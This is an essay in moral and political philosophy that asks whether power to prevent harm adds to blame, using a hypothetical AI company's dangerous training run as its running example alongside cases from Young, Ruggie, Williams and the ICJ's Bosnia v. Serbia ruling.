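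They need not all do the same thing. McKeown explains that Young asks people to consider four features of their own position:

- Power is their capacity to change the injustice.
- Privilege is how much they benefit from it.
- Interest is how far it affects them, or how much they care about it.
- Collective ability is whether they already belong to an organisation that could do something about it.

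A middle-class shopper can more easily afford ethically made clothes than a working-class shopper. A factory worker has little power alone but a strong interest in better conditions, and can join a union if it is safe.

Power therefore plays a smaller role for Young than for Jonas or Goodin. The two shoppers are responsible because they take part in the clothing trade, and their power helps determine what they should do. A billionaire with no connection to the trade would have no such responsibility, whereas Goodin might say the billionaire has a duty to help simply because the workers would benefit so much.

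Young keeps this responsibility apart from blame for two main reasons. The first is that nobody can be said to have caused a structural injustice knowingly and intentionally. The shopper's purchase makes no traceable difference to any particular worker, and buying a shirt is not normally a wrong. The second is practical, since political responsibility, in her words, "seeks less to reckon debts than to bring about results" (quoted in Erck, *Taking responsibility responsibly*, 2023). Young still wants people to study the past, but to learn how an injustice continues and where they could interrupt it.

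The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to leaving blame out. According to Erck, she argues that if people have a responsibility to work against an injustice and do nothing, they have done something wrong and others may rightly blame them. This seems correct, but it is compatible with much of Young's distinction. A shopper who does nothing about sweatshops may be to blame for that inaction without being to blame for the existence of sweatshops.

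Young's reasons for withholding blame are also weaker when people know what they are doing and their contribution is easy to trace. Both conditions hold for the twelve people in the AI company, so the liability model fits them quite well. The social connection model better fits the competition between AI companies, where each may speed up because the others do and no single company sets the pace.

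### How people come to lack power

Schiff admires Young's theory but argues that it treats power as a possession, like money, and makes responsibility depend on having it. Schiff grants that this is appealing, since it would be unreasonable to expect as much from the poor as from the rich, but objects that it hides how social conditions make people powerless and so draws attention away from changing those conditions.

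This view may also shut out the powerless. Schiff cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that refugees and stateless people could not be politically responsible for anything, and that this complete innocence placed them outside humanity. Saying that exploited workers have no responsibility might similarly suggest that they have no say in what should change. Giving them more resources would not be enough, according to Schiff, because people on both sides of inequality tend to see it as a matter of luck or hard work, or as just the way things are. Schiff would ask how to increase everyone's capacity to respond rather than who is responsible.

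Part of this criticism does not apply to Young. By McKeown's account, she gives responsibilities to the victims of injustice, and she includes collective ability among her four considerations because people with little power individually may have much more as a group. This is close to Arendt's idea, which Schiff finds promising, that power arises when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. The ten engineers are an example, because they are weak individually but could delay the run together.

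Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, point out that people's abilities can change. If there are good reasons for a group to take on more responsibility, its members may have a duty to become more able, and others may have a duty to help them. People who lack power now are excused from what they cannot do, but those with power may have to share it. Adding this point to the power view answers Schiff's worry about ignoring the origins of powerlessness, but it requires an independent reason, such as fairness, for spreading power more widely.

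### Companies with influence over others

A practical dispute about power and duty took place at the United Nations. In 2000, the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for businesses, urged companies to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". Three years later, draft UN rules went further and would have imposed obligations on companies within their spheres of activity and influence. The UN then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie, the main drafter of the Global Compact, to clarify companies' responsibilities.

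In 2008 Ruggie rejected the sphere of influence as a way of defining companies' human rights responsibilities. Wood (2012) recounts in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* that Ruggie thought the phrase confused impact with leverage. A company has an impact when its own activities or relationships cause harm, and leverage when it can influence somebody else who is causing harm or could prevent it. Ruggie argued that making companies responsible wherever they had leverage would assume that "can implies ought" and make them answer for abuses they had neither caused nor contributed to. He also feared that such a rule would invite political interference and strategic manipulation. For example, a government might neglect its own duties in the hope that a rich mining company would take over its schools and hospitals.

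Wood, a legal scholar, replies that leverage can create a duty if four conditions hold:

- The company has a morally significant connection to the people committing the abuse or to the victims.
- It can make a difference.
- It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
- The actual or threatened abuse is serious enough.

Suppose a clothing company buys half the output of a factory whose owner locks the fire exits. The company could get them unlocked by threatening to take its orders elsewhere. On Wood's view, it has a duty to try. A bank that has some influence over the owner but has never dealt with the factory lacks the connection this duty requires, unless something else links it to the abuse.

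Wood also draws support from Ruggie's own position. Ruggie held that companies could be responsible for harms that arose through their business relationships, even if they did not contribute to those harms. Wood argues that in such cases the responsibility must rest on the company's ability to influence its partners, because it cannot rest on contribution. Ruggie's final *Guiding Principles*, published in 2011, accepted a limited version of responsibility based on leverage.

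By then the two positions were fairly close. Only one of Wood's four conditions concerns effectiveness, so he does not infer "ought" from "can" alone. Ruggie was right that the ability to influence someone is too weak a basis for a duty on its own, at least for ordinary abuses. But Wood's conditions meet most of this objection, and it would be strange if the clothing company could ignore the locked exits because someone else controlled them.

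Under this distinction, Ruggie's objection does little to relieve the leaders of an AI company of responsibility for their own systems. If they start a training run and the model does harm, the harm is an impact. Their influence over rival companies is leverage, and so is the influence of a business that rents computers to them. A duty to make rivals slow down therefore needs more justification than a duty not to start a dangerous run.

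### Who should act first

Even if several agents have enough power to create a duty, they still need to know who should go first. Williams argues that capacity alone does not determine this. Remedying an injustice usually takes many contributors and many years, and nearly everyone could contribute something. A rule that gives a duty to everyone with some capacity would therefore leave them, like Miller's onlookers in the street, not knowing who should act first.

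Williams illustrates the alternative with a burning building. If a firefighter is present, she should go in first, because society has trained and equipped her for that role. If she needs help, we might turn to the strongest bystander, but it would matter if one of the bystanders had started the fire. Williams therefore ranks agents with an assigned role first. Those who took part in the injustice come next, in order of how far they participated, and everyone else follows, in order of how effectively they could help.

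One difficulty is that the person who started the fire may be unable to put it right. Williams imagines that she uses a wheelchair and cannot enter the building. She could still call the fire station, coordinate the rescuers or bring them water, so she is not excused. This reply is sensible, but it changes what she has to do. Someone else must still carry the victims out, and the best way to choose that person is by capacity.

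Williams also accepts that in a famine, a corporation that had no part in causing it but has enough money to help save millions of lives would stand well behind the state and several other agents in the queue. Many readers will find this hard to believe. Williams defends it by citing the corporation's obligations to its employees, customers and investors. Those obligations might justify keeping some of its money, but surely not all of it if the agents ahead of it were doing nothing.

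Williams's second group, the participants in an injustice, also depends partly on power, because it includes a bystander who has some power to stop the injustice and lets it happen. Without that power, the same bystander would presumably not be a participant, so the ranking depends on capacity more than it appears to.

It also gives no answer in the version of the AI case where all twelve people enter an approval code. Assuming nobody has been given the job of stopping unsafe runs, the first group is empty. The twelve participated equally, so they are tied in the second. A natural amendment would break the tie by capacity, which would give the chief executive the first duty to stop.

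### Responsibility for the direction of AI

Persson and Hedlund, a philosopher and a political scientist at Lund University, ask who should guide AI development in a beneficial direction. They set aside whom to blame when something goes wrong. They take five principles for sharing responsibility from debates about climate change and apply each to AI.

- *Effectiveness:* responsibility should go to those who can produce the best results. This favours large companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich countries.
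- *Equality:* everyone could have the same share, but differences in knowledge, money and power make this impossible for now. If the aim is instead to spread the benefits and risks of AI more equally, it would probably help to involve a wider range of people.
- *Desert:* people who create risks, or potential benefits, should take on more responsibility. This points to companies and governments, and to individuals who work on AI.
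- *Need:* those most vulnerable to the effects of AI could have less responsibility, to spare them a burden, or more, to give them a say. Persson and Hedlund think that giving them less would risk reducing their influence.
- *Ability:* those with more knowledge, money, control or political influence should do more.

Whether responsibility is assigned by effectiveness, desert or ability, companies and states tend to have more of it than individuals, and influential individuals more than others. This agreement somewhat supports the view that the leaders of AI companies have greater duties than most people. The support is weaker than three independent criteria would provide, because effectiveness depends heavily on ability, and the people who create the most risk are often those with the most control.

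Like Ruggie, Persson and Hedlund reject the idea that "can" implies "ought" as a general rule. They add that rejecting it is especially important with technology, where being able to do something is often a poor reason for doing it. But they think the inference makes sense to some degree when people already agree that something should be done and are only deciding who should do it. In that case, anyone who can help guide AI in a good direction should do so, as long as the burden on them is reasonable. This is compatible with Ruggie's conclusion, because he was discussing where a company's obligations begin.

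They warn that giving more responsibility to those who are already powerful may make them more powerful still, because responsibility requires influence. It would be irrational for an organisation to make its board responsible for its finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. A chief executive could similarly argue that the duty to make AI safe is a reason to keep control of the most advanced models. The duty to prevent harm does not by itself justify this, because one way to fulfil it may be to stop, or to accept outside control.

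On the power view, governments have strong duties too. A government can require every company in its territory to stop, which no chief executive can do, and this would partly remove the worry that a rival will carry on. But an agent's duty to prevent harm does not halve because a second agent could also prevent it. Goodin describes a poor swimmer drowning at an equal distance from two lifeguards, either of whom could save him. If neither moves, Goodin holds each fully to blame for the death. An executive who continues a dangerous run because the government could stop it is much like a lifeguard who stays on the beach because another is on duty.

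## The view that unused power adds blame of its own

Goodin blames each lifeguard for the swimmer's death because each could have saved him, although neither put him in danger. If Goodin is right, people can be to blame solely for leaving a power unused. Some would apply the same reasoning to people who also helped to cause the harm. On their view, a chief executive who takes part in a dangerous training run is to blame both for taking part and for not using the power to cancel it, while an engineer who contributes equally but could not have stopped the run is to blame only for taking part.

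### The argument from capacity to blame

Suppose an executive could have halted a dangerous project and let it continue. The argument that she is to blame runs as follows:

1. She could have made the harm less likely at a reasonable cost.
2. Because she could, she had a duty to do so.
3. She knew this.
4. She did not do so.
5. She is therefore to blame for failing to do so.

The word "could" in the first premise is ambiguous. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré's *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998) distinguishes what people are generally able to do from what they could have done in the precise circumstances, including the impulses they felt at the time. Someone who usually clears a six-foot ditch can jump it in the general sense, even if they fall in today. Honoré thinks criminal law should use the general sense, and it suits moral blame too. An executive who has cancelled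 projects before cannot excuse herself by saying that this time her ambition was too strong. But she must also have had an opportunity to use her ability to cancel projects, which she would not have had if she was unconscious in hospital when the project began.

A person can also be to blame for lacking a power. Mumford and Anjum discuss a bystander who never learned first aid and so cannot help a collapsed man. They suggest that the bystander may have had an earlier responsibility to learn. Similarly, an executive who signs a contract that prevents her from stopping a project may be to blame for signing it, even if she is not to blame for failing to stop the project.

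The second premise does not follow from ability alone, as Ruggie and Wood both recognised. The sacrifice required of the person also has to be reasonable. Mumford and Anjum give the example of a gay athlete who could become a role model by coming out. We might praise an athlete for doing so without necessarily blaming one who kept quiet, because the personal sacrifice could be great.

The argument is circular if a sacrifice counts as reasonable whenever morality requires someone to make it, because the first premise then already contains the duty that the second is supposed to derive. To avoid this, we have to describe the sacrifice in other terms, such as money, lost jobs or delayed medical treatments, and then argue that preventing the harm is worth it. People who disagree about whether the executive had a duty to halt often disagree about whether preventing the harm was worth the sacrifice.

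The third premise is that the executive knows the project is dangerous and that a halt would reduce the danger. It is less clear whether she also has to know that she ought to halt it. She may sincerely believe that continuing is right because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. If she has tested this argument against its best critics, she has some excuse even if she is wrong, but she has much less if she accepted it because it was convenient.

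As for the fourth premise, people often act but do less than they should have. Suppose an executive publishes a warning and pays for safety research, but lets the training run go ahead. If her duty was to reduce the risk as far as she could without unreasonable sacrifice, and she could have halted the run without one, she has still failed in that duty.

Even if all four premises are true, she may have an excuse. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, argue that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. That opportunity consists of normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise reasons and to act on them, which a severe mental illness can take away. A person has situational control if her circumstances leave her free to use those abilities, and she can lose it if a kidnapper threatens her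 children.

Brink has since developed this idea into a general theory of culpability. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, criticises the theory for failing to account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. If the executive's culpability depends on whether she was able to recognise her duty, whether she actually recognised it seems not to matter. Yet someone who knowingly does wrong often seems worse than someone who makes an honest moral mistake. A sensible repair is to let the third premise cover both people who knew of their duty and people who would have known with reasonable care, and to blame the second group less.

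The argument is convincing with that repair and the added premise that she had no excuse. It also applies to someone who did nothing to cause the harm.

### Responsibility for omissions

A premise of the argument is that people can be responsible for what they did not do. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this premise in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), the book Mumford and Anjum are replying to. Like them, Moore denies that an omission can be a cause. But a harm can depend on an omission, in the sense that it would not have happened if the person had acted. According to Mumford and Anjum, Moore claims that having the ability to prevent a harm and not doing so can be enough to make someone responsible for it.

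Mumford and Anjum think this is basically right, but they find the test too strict because no action is guaranteed to succeed. If Spider-Man had tried to stop the burglar, another superhero, the Hulk, might have held him back. They ask instead whether an attempt would have tended to prevent the crime. They think it would have, since Spider-Man could have caught the burglar almost effortlessly. In their view, the Hulk's power to interfere does not reduce Spider-Man's responsibility.

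This revision suits harms that nobody can be sure of preventing. An executive who could have made a disaster less likely cannot excuse herself by pointing out that it might have happened anyway. But the revision also weakens the connection between her omission and the harm. Knowing that people would have survived had she acted gives us a reason to hold her responsible for their deaths, but if we know only that acting would have tended to save them, it is less clear that we can hold her responsible for more than not trying.

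In both versions, the ability to prevent a harm matters only if the person ought to have used it. Mumford and Anjum describe a man who keeps turpentine in an old water bottle where other people can reach it. He does not cause anyone to drink it, but nobody would have drunk it if he had stored it properly. Mumford and Anjum would call him negligent because he needlessly created a danger and took no precautions. The shop that sold him the turpentine could also have prevented the accident by refusing to serve him, but nobody would blame the shop, because it had no duty to turn him away.

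### From the breach to the harm

On this argument, the executive is to blame for breaching a duty, and would be even if no harm had followed. Suppose two executives each continue a project that has a 10 per cent chance of killing many people, and only one of the projects ends in disaster. Both executives took the same risk for the same reasons, and the outcomes differed only by luck.

Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky executive deserves more blame. Some hold that people deserve blame only for their choices and attitudes, so both executives deserve the same amount. Honoré argues that blame can properly depend on luck, because anyone who acts takes a chance on the outcome, and people who accept the credit when they are lucky cannot disown the result when they are unlucky. On an intermediate view, the executives are equally bad, but the unlucky one has more to answer for because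 she is to blame for deaths.

Anyone who thinks people can be to blame for a harm itself must explain how the harm is linked to their fault. Bjornsson (2022) proposes that a person is to blame for something bad if it is explained "in a normal way" by their responding less well to moral values than they should have. If the executive let the project continue because she cared too little about the possible victims, and people died as a result, her lack of concern helps explain their deaths. Someone who responded to moral values as well as anyone could demand is not to blame, even if the outcome was terrible. On this view, how much a person is to blame depends on how bad the outcome was and how far they fell short.

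It is debatable whether this account gives more blame to a person with more power. In the case where twelve people enter approval codes, the outcome and the shortcoming are the same for all of them. Everyone's lack of concern helps explain how the run started. But only the chief executive's lack of concern explains why nobody prevented it, because an engineer who had cared enough to refuse would have been replaced. If that kind of explanation counts, the chief executive is more closely connected to the harm than the others are; otherwise, all twelve are equally connected to it.

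### Bosnia v. Serbia

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, faced a similar gap between breach and harm in a case about genocide. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in Bosnia, and killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. Bosnia had already sued neighbouring Yugoslavia, the state that later became Serbia, at the ICJ. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had broken its duty to prevent it.

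Under paragraph 430 of the judgment, this duty requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but not to succeed. How much it has to do depends first on its "capacity to influence effectively" the people who are committing genocide or are likely to. This capacity varies with the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with those people, and what international law allows it to do. Because Yugoslavia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs, it had more influence over them than any other party to the Genocide Convention. Its authorities said they had been powerless, but the judges thought this hardly fitted their known influence. Yugoslavia had not shown that it had taken any action.

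In the same paragraph, the judges held that it is irrelevant whether a state claims or "even proves" that everything it could reasonably have done would have failed. They gave three reasons. Such a claim is generally hard to prove. The duty is to make an effort, so a state that makes none has broken it whatever the effort would have achieved. And several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* adds that a state may have discretion over how to act, but that "passivity or indifference" breaches the duty.

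The point about combined efforts applies beyond genocide. If each of five AI companies could excuse itself by saying that the other four would carry on, none would have a duty to stop, even though all five together could remove the danger. Under the judges' reasoning, this excuse fails. That reasoning does not show that a company must halt alone, since the ICJ required only measures that might have contributed to prevention, and other measures may be better, such as offering to stop if the others do.

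The judges also set a lower standard of knowledge for this duty than for complicity. An accomplice has to know that genocide is under way or about to begin, whereas the duty to prevent it arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. In another trial, the American general Wesley Clark testified that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so, but the judges still took his reported warning as a sign that the dangers were known. A warning can therefore be evidence against the person who gave it, and AI executives who warn of a catastrophe make it harder to claim later that they did not foresee one.

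Bosnia asked for full compensation for the damage. The judges had not needed to decide whether the genocide would have happened anyway to find a breach. But they explained in paragraph 462 that this question mattered for compensation, which required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the victims' losses. They could not conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Yugoslavia had done its duty, so Bosnia received only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation.

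The case is only a partial guide to moral blame. The judges said they were not setting a general rule for every duty of prevention, and they did not rank anyone's guilt. They also held that a state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Morally, we would still criticise a government that ignored a serious risk of genocide, even if none followed.

The requirement of certainty also seems too strict for blame. If pressure from Yugoslavia had a 40 per cent chance of stopping the killing, Yugoslavia's inaction deprived the victims of a valuable chance of survival, even if nobody could show that they would have lived. A court that has to decide whether one event caused another may have to disregard that lost chance, but blame comes in degrees, so it can reflect the loss.

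### Difficulty and opportunity

One reason to blame powerful people more is that they could have done the right thing more easily. Nelkin argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) that how much blame a person deserves depends partly on how difficult it was to act well. An act can be difficult because it takes a lot of effort or requires a large sacrifice. Suppose one executive can halt a project by signing a form, while another would have to spend three months fighting a hostile board. If both let their projects continue, the first executive seems more to blame.

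This may be because refusing to sign a form shows less concern for the victims than shrinking from a three-month struggle. If so, ease is only evidence of a bad motive, as with the rich man who ignores a famine. It can also be misleading evidence. The second executive may have been equally indifferent, and so never considered fighting the board. Some philosophers conclude that difficulty does not itself affect how much blame anyone deserves and is at best a rough guide to other things that do.

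Some kinds of difficulty don't excuse anyone. A spiteful person may find it very hard to be kind, and an executive who longs to be first may find it agonising to stop. We don't blame them any less, because their difficulty comes from the fault we blame them for.

Brink and Nelkin offer another way to understand why difficulty matters. If blame is fair only when people had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, those who had an excellent opportunity have less ground to complain about being blamed. How easy it was to avoid the wrong then matters to blame, regardless of what it reveals about motive.

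However, a person can have an opportunity to avoid wrongdoing without being able to prevent harm. The engineer with an approval code could not have prevented the run, but she could easily have refused to take part in it. Her opportunity to avoid the wrong of taking part was as good as the chief executive's. The chief executive could also have stopped the run, and so can be to blame for failing to stop it, a further wrong that the engineer could not have committed.

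This view risks counting the same choice twice. Suppose two men each push an enemy into a lake and watch him drown, but only one of them can swim. The swimmer could have saved his victim after the push, and his refusal to do so is plausibly a second wrong. The chief executive, by contrast, makes only one decision, because entering the code and failing to stop the run are the same choice under two descriptions. Her power may make that choice worse, but it does not give her another choice to answer for. In practice, though, a training run may last for months, so an executive who could stop it at any time is more like the swimmer. The engineers also have repeated chances to withdraw from the work.

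### Whether exceptional power adds blame

Low capacity often excuses people, but it does not follow that high capacity makes them more to blame. Honoré holds that people deserve less blame the more their capacity for rational decision is impaired, but admits that it is remarkably difficult to say why. He suggests an analogy with a race in which people with impaired capacities start from behind. Punishing them as severely as everyone else would be like adding weight to the horse that already carries the most.

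On this account, blame decreases as a person's abilities fall below normal. Honoré does not suggest that people with above-normal abilities are more to blame, and this seems right for the capacity to make rational decisions. A brilliant shoplifter is no more to blame than one of ordinary intelligence. The handicap analogy is less clear on this point, since in real handicap races the best horses carry the heaviest weights.

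The opposite view has some support in the debate about human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities. Some philosophers argue that enhanced people would be "hyperresponsible", and so more to blame for their wrongs than ordinary people. In one example from this debate, a stunt driver is about to collide with an oncoming car. He can swerve into a hitchhiker, or drive up the back of a flat-bed lorry and land safely on the road beyond. Almost anyone else who hit the lorry would die. He is tired of stunts after a day's filming, so he kills the hitchhiker.

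The stunt driver is more to blame than an ordinary driver in the same position, who would have to choose between the hitchhiker's life and his own. But an ordinary driver who could have missed the hitchhiker just by braking, and did not bother, seems as bad as the stunt driver. The stunt driver's skill takes away an excuse that other people would have had, without making him worse than anyone else who could easily have avoided killing someone.

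Similar reasoning applies to an exhausted surgeon who makes a fatal mistake. If a safe and effective drug would have restored her concentration, and she had no good reason to refuse it, exhaustion is a weaker excuse. She is in the same position as a surgeon who could have rested but chose not to. New abilities can therefore increase the number of harms people are to blame for without creating a higher level of blame.

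Hyperresponsibility is least attractive when the ability is a moral one. Two drone operators might wrongly obey an order to drop a bomb that they know will kill civilians, one feeling nothing and the other horrified but obeying out of fear. If a greater capacity for moral concern increased blame, the second would be more to blame because he has a conscience, which is hard to believe. It would be equally strange to blame an executive more for being troubled by the risks of AI, although her knowledge of those risks does limit her excuses.

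Once a person is competent, informed and able to act without real sacrifice, more ability therefore cannot increase their blame by removing excuses, because none are left. But power can also affect how serious a wrong is. Suppose one person refuses to press a button that would save a stranger, and another refuses to press one that would save 200. Pressing is equally easy for both, and neither has any excuse. The second refusal still seems graver, because justifying it would take a much weightier reason. If so, exceptional power can add to a person's blame by making the neglected duty more important.

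### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI project has a 10 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. If the executive halts it, the chance falls only to 8 per cent, because a rival may build something similar. If one engineer resigns, it falls to 9.99 per cent. In expectation, the halt prevents 200 deaths (2 per cent of 10,000) and the resignation prevents one (0.01 per cent of 10,000).

The halt would cost $1 billion. Investors and employees would bear most of this, and the executive would lose $50 million from a fortune of $1 billion. If the engineer resigned, she would lose $300,000, half of her savings, and nobody else would lose anything.

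| | Executive halts the project | Engineer resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | Falls from 10% to 8% | Falls from 10% to 9.99% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 200 | 1 |
| Total cost | $1 billion | $300,000 |
| Total cost per expected death prevented | $5 million | $300,000 |
| Loss as a share of the person's own wealth | 5% | 50% |

The resignation is the cheaper way to save lives by total cost. But the executive would give up a twentieth of her wealth to prevent 200 expected deaths, while the engineer would give up half of hers to prevent one. The executive therefore has a much weaker case that her duty is too demanding.

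Losses to other people play a different role. If the company would otherwise have spent the $1 billion on vaccines that saved 400 lives, the executive might have no duty to halt, however little she would lose herself. The total loss helps determine whether halting is right, while her own loss helps determine whether we can demand it of her and how bad it is if she refuses.

If the benefits of the halt outweigh everything lost by it, the executive has a duty to halt. The engineer's capacity to prevent harm may not give her a duty to resign, because her sacrifice would be so large and the benefit so small. In that case she is not to blame for failing to prevent the harm, although she may still be to blame for working on the project.

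Now suppose that the engineer has an equally good job offer elsewhere. She should resign, since even one expected death is a strong reason to act when she would lose nothing by acting. If both she and the executive carry on with the project, both have failed in a duty to make the harm less likely. The executive failed to prevent 200 times as many expected deaths, but few people would say that she deserves 200 times as much blame. If blame depends only on people's attitudes, and the two are equally indifferent, they deserve the same amount. If it also depends on the importance of the duty they neglected, the executive deserves more, though there is no obvious formula for how much more.

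Both kinds of blame depend on the figures that each person had good reason to believe. Suppose the board had secretly decided to overrule any halt. The executive could not then have prevented the harm, but if she thought she could prevent 200 expected deaths and chose not to try, it is hard to see why the board's secret decision should reduce her blame. Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black supports the same judgement, since Black's hidden plan to intervene has no effect on Jones's reasons for acting.

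If the disaster happens and 10,000 people die, there is a 20 per cent chance that the halt would have saved them, because it would have removed two of the ten percentage points of risk. This assumes that the halt could not have caused a disaster that would otherwise have been avoided. The chance that the engineer's resignation would have saved them is 0.1 per cent. Because there is an 80 per cent chance that the people would have died even if the executive had halted the project, a court that used the ICJ's test would not order her to compensate their families for failing to prevent the deaths. She is to blame for refusing to give 10,000 people a better chance of survival, but to blame her for the deaths themselves, we would have to look at what she did to bring them about.

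## The view that blame follows causal contribution and fault

On another view, only what the executive did can make her to blame for the deaths. People are to blame for a harm to the extent that they helped cause it and were at fault in doing so, and failing to use a power to prevent it does not make them more to blame. So if the twelve people who enter approval codes have contributed equally and are equally at fault, they are equally to blame for what the model does, even though only the chief executive could have stopped the run.

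On this view, people are to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it and were at fault. An engineer who carefully builds a bridge that collapses in an unforeseeable earthquake has contributed to deaths without being at fault. A man who merely hopes that the bridge will fall has a fault but has contributed nothing. Supporters of the view can still criticise a bystander who lets a child drown, but they would blame her for not helping rather than for the death.

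### The contribution principle

A similar principle appears in the debate about world poverty. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry 2005) discusses the widely held view that people are responsible for addressing others' acute deprivation insofar as they have contributed to it. On this view, a country whose trade policy ruined farmers abroad would owe them help that an equally rich country without such a policy would not owe.

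The contribution principle assigns remedial responsibility, and it needs two changes before we can use it to assign blame, one of which is a higher standard of evidence. Barry argues that even people who merely suspect that they contributed substantially to a deprivation should try to address it, because it is better to err in favour of those who are suffering. He contrasts this with the courts, where wrongly holding someone responsible is more worrying. Blame is like a court's verdict in this respect. If a factory may have poisoned a village's water, it is reasonable to ask the owners to send clean water before anyone knows whether it did, but it would be unfair to blame them for the poisoning on the same evidence.

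The other change is to require fault. *Global deprivation—whose duties?* (2008) objects that causing a deprivation gives someone a special duty to bear its costs only if they violated a duty not to cause it. In a supporting example from Jubb, a cheap supermarket opens in a neighbourhood, people start to shop there, and the owners of the older shops lose their livelihoods. All the shoppers contributed to this, but they owe the shopkeepers no more than other citizens do.

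However, people can owe compensation without breaching a duty, like Miller's driver who damages a parked car on the way to hospital. Blame does seem to require a breach of duty, since nobody would blame the driver or the shoppers.

Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, makes a similar distinction for harms that groups cause. Kelly thinks a member who contributed very little, and from a seemingly innocent motive, may deserve less blame but still have a duty to help repair the damage.

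### Equal power, unequal contributions

The contribution view gets some support from cases where two people have the same power to prevent a harm but only one of them helps cause it. Suppose a billionaire could have bought the AI company and cancelled its training run, at no greater sacrifice than the chief executive would have made by cancelling it. If neither acts and the run causes harm, the chief executive seems more to blame, because she started the run.

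In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish duties based on a mere ability to help from duties based on having contributed to a harm, and they argue that contributing makes a duty more stringent. The more stringent a duty is, the harder it is to justify neglecting it because of the sacrifice it requires, and the more a person who neglects it has to do to put things right. Nobody may break an innocent person's leg just to avoid a large expense, and anyone who does owes a great deal in compensation. By contrast, Barry and Øverland think the duty to help someone in severe need ordinarily requires only a moderate sacrifice.

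These cases show that contribution matters, but not that power is irrelevant, because the billionaire and the chief executive have the same power and differ in what they contributed. To find out whether power matters too, we have to keep the contributions equal and vary the power.

In *Material Contribution, Responsibility, and Liability*, Barry accepts that bystanders cannot be responsible for initiating a threat, but argues that they can be responsible for its persistence, or for culpably failing to prevent someone else from initiating it. He thinks such bystanders can forfeit their right not to be harmed in the defence of others.

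A better argument for ignoring power starts from the executive whose board has secretly decided to overrule any halt. An executive at another company approves a similar project for the same reason, and she really could halt it. If both assume that they could stop their projects, the first executive seems no less to blame than the second.

The argument is weaker if both executives know whether they could stop their projects. The executive with the final say then signs knowing that her refusal would protect people. She disregards a reason to refuse that the other executive, who believes a refusal would achieve nothing, does not have. Supporters of the contribution view can accept this difference because they already treat knowledge as part of fault. But power then does affect blame, through what powerful people know about their own position.

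The twelve people who enter approval codes all know the same facts, including that only the chief executive can stop the run. She enters her code knowing that her refusal would prevent the harm, while each engineer knows that a replacement would take over if they refused. Even if blame depends only on contribution and fault, the twelve may not be equally at fault.

### Ability as a condition of blame

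Supporters of the contribution view can also explain why, before blaming people, we ask what they were able to do. Ability may be a condition of blame without being a ground of it. A condition must hold for a person to be blameworthy at all, whereas a ground is part of what makes them blameworthy, and more of it can make them more blameworthy. Similarly, a driving licence requires adequate eyesight, but perfect eyesight does not earn anyone a better licence.

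Kelly treats the ability to understand moral reasons and be moved by them as a condition of being to blame. The capacity to prevent a harm might also be a condition of being to blame for not preventing it. A chief executive who had this capacity cannot excuse herself by saying that she was powerless, but lacking that excuse is not a further offence.

The line between a condition and a ground may depend on what we take for granted. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a similar distinction in the law. When lightning burns down a forest, the fire needs both the lightning and the oxygen in the air, but normally only the lightning counts as a cause and the oxygen counts as a condition. In an analysis of fires on Mount Everest, where the amount of oxygen might matter, the oxygen could well be a cause. One could treat an ability as a background condition when everyone has it and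 as a ground of blame when only one person does. All twelve people could have refused to enter a code, so that ability does not distinguish them, but only the chief executive could have stopped the run.

This comparison shows why we would mention the chief executive first if asked why nobody stopped the run. It does not show that she is more to blame, because what we mention depends on what the listener wants to know. A stronger reply is that an ability can be a condition of having a duty and also determine how much is at stake in it, as with the buttons that would save one stranger or 200. Supporters of the contribution view must either deny that this difference affects blame or say that it does so only through what each person knew and cared about.

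### How common unused power is

Another argument for the contribution view is that almost everyone could prevent some harms that they don't prevent. A retired teacher with $50,000 in savings could pay for strangers' medicines or spend her evenings campaigning for safer roads. She cannot do everything, but she could prevent many of the harms that she does nothing about. If each of these harms added to her blame, she might be to blame for more deaths than most murderers, and so might nearly everyone else with savings.

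This is a good reason not to blame people for every harm they had the power to prevent. But the argument that bases blame on capacity applies only where preventing the harm would take a reasonable sacrifice, so the teacher may not be to blame for most of the harms she could have prevented.

She may be to blame for some of them. Barry and Øverland think that affluent people have to make moderate sacrifices for others in need, though they reject the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people are ordinarily required to make very large ones. Affluent people who consistently fail to make moderate sacrifices can be required to make much larger ones.

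Causal contributions are also very common. Most people who drive cars or heat their homes add to climate change. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland ask whether it is wrong to contribute to such a harm when far fewer contributors might have been enough to cause it. In their book, they argue that people who know they make no difference to a harm have less stringent responsibilities as a result, but still significantly more stringent ones than people who are not involved at all.

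Blaming people for every contribution to a harm would mean blaming almost everyone, as would blaming them for every unused power to prevent one. Supporters of the contribution view avoid this by requiring fault, and supporters of blame for unused power avoid it by requiring a duty to act. The fact that unused power is common therefore does not favour either side.

### Avoiding power to avoid blame

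If having power increased blame, people could protect themselves from blame by having less power. A chief executive might give the decision whether to halt a project to a committee of nine, so that no member could be sure of stopping it. Conscientious people might turn down senior jobs and leave them to people who care less about being to blame.

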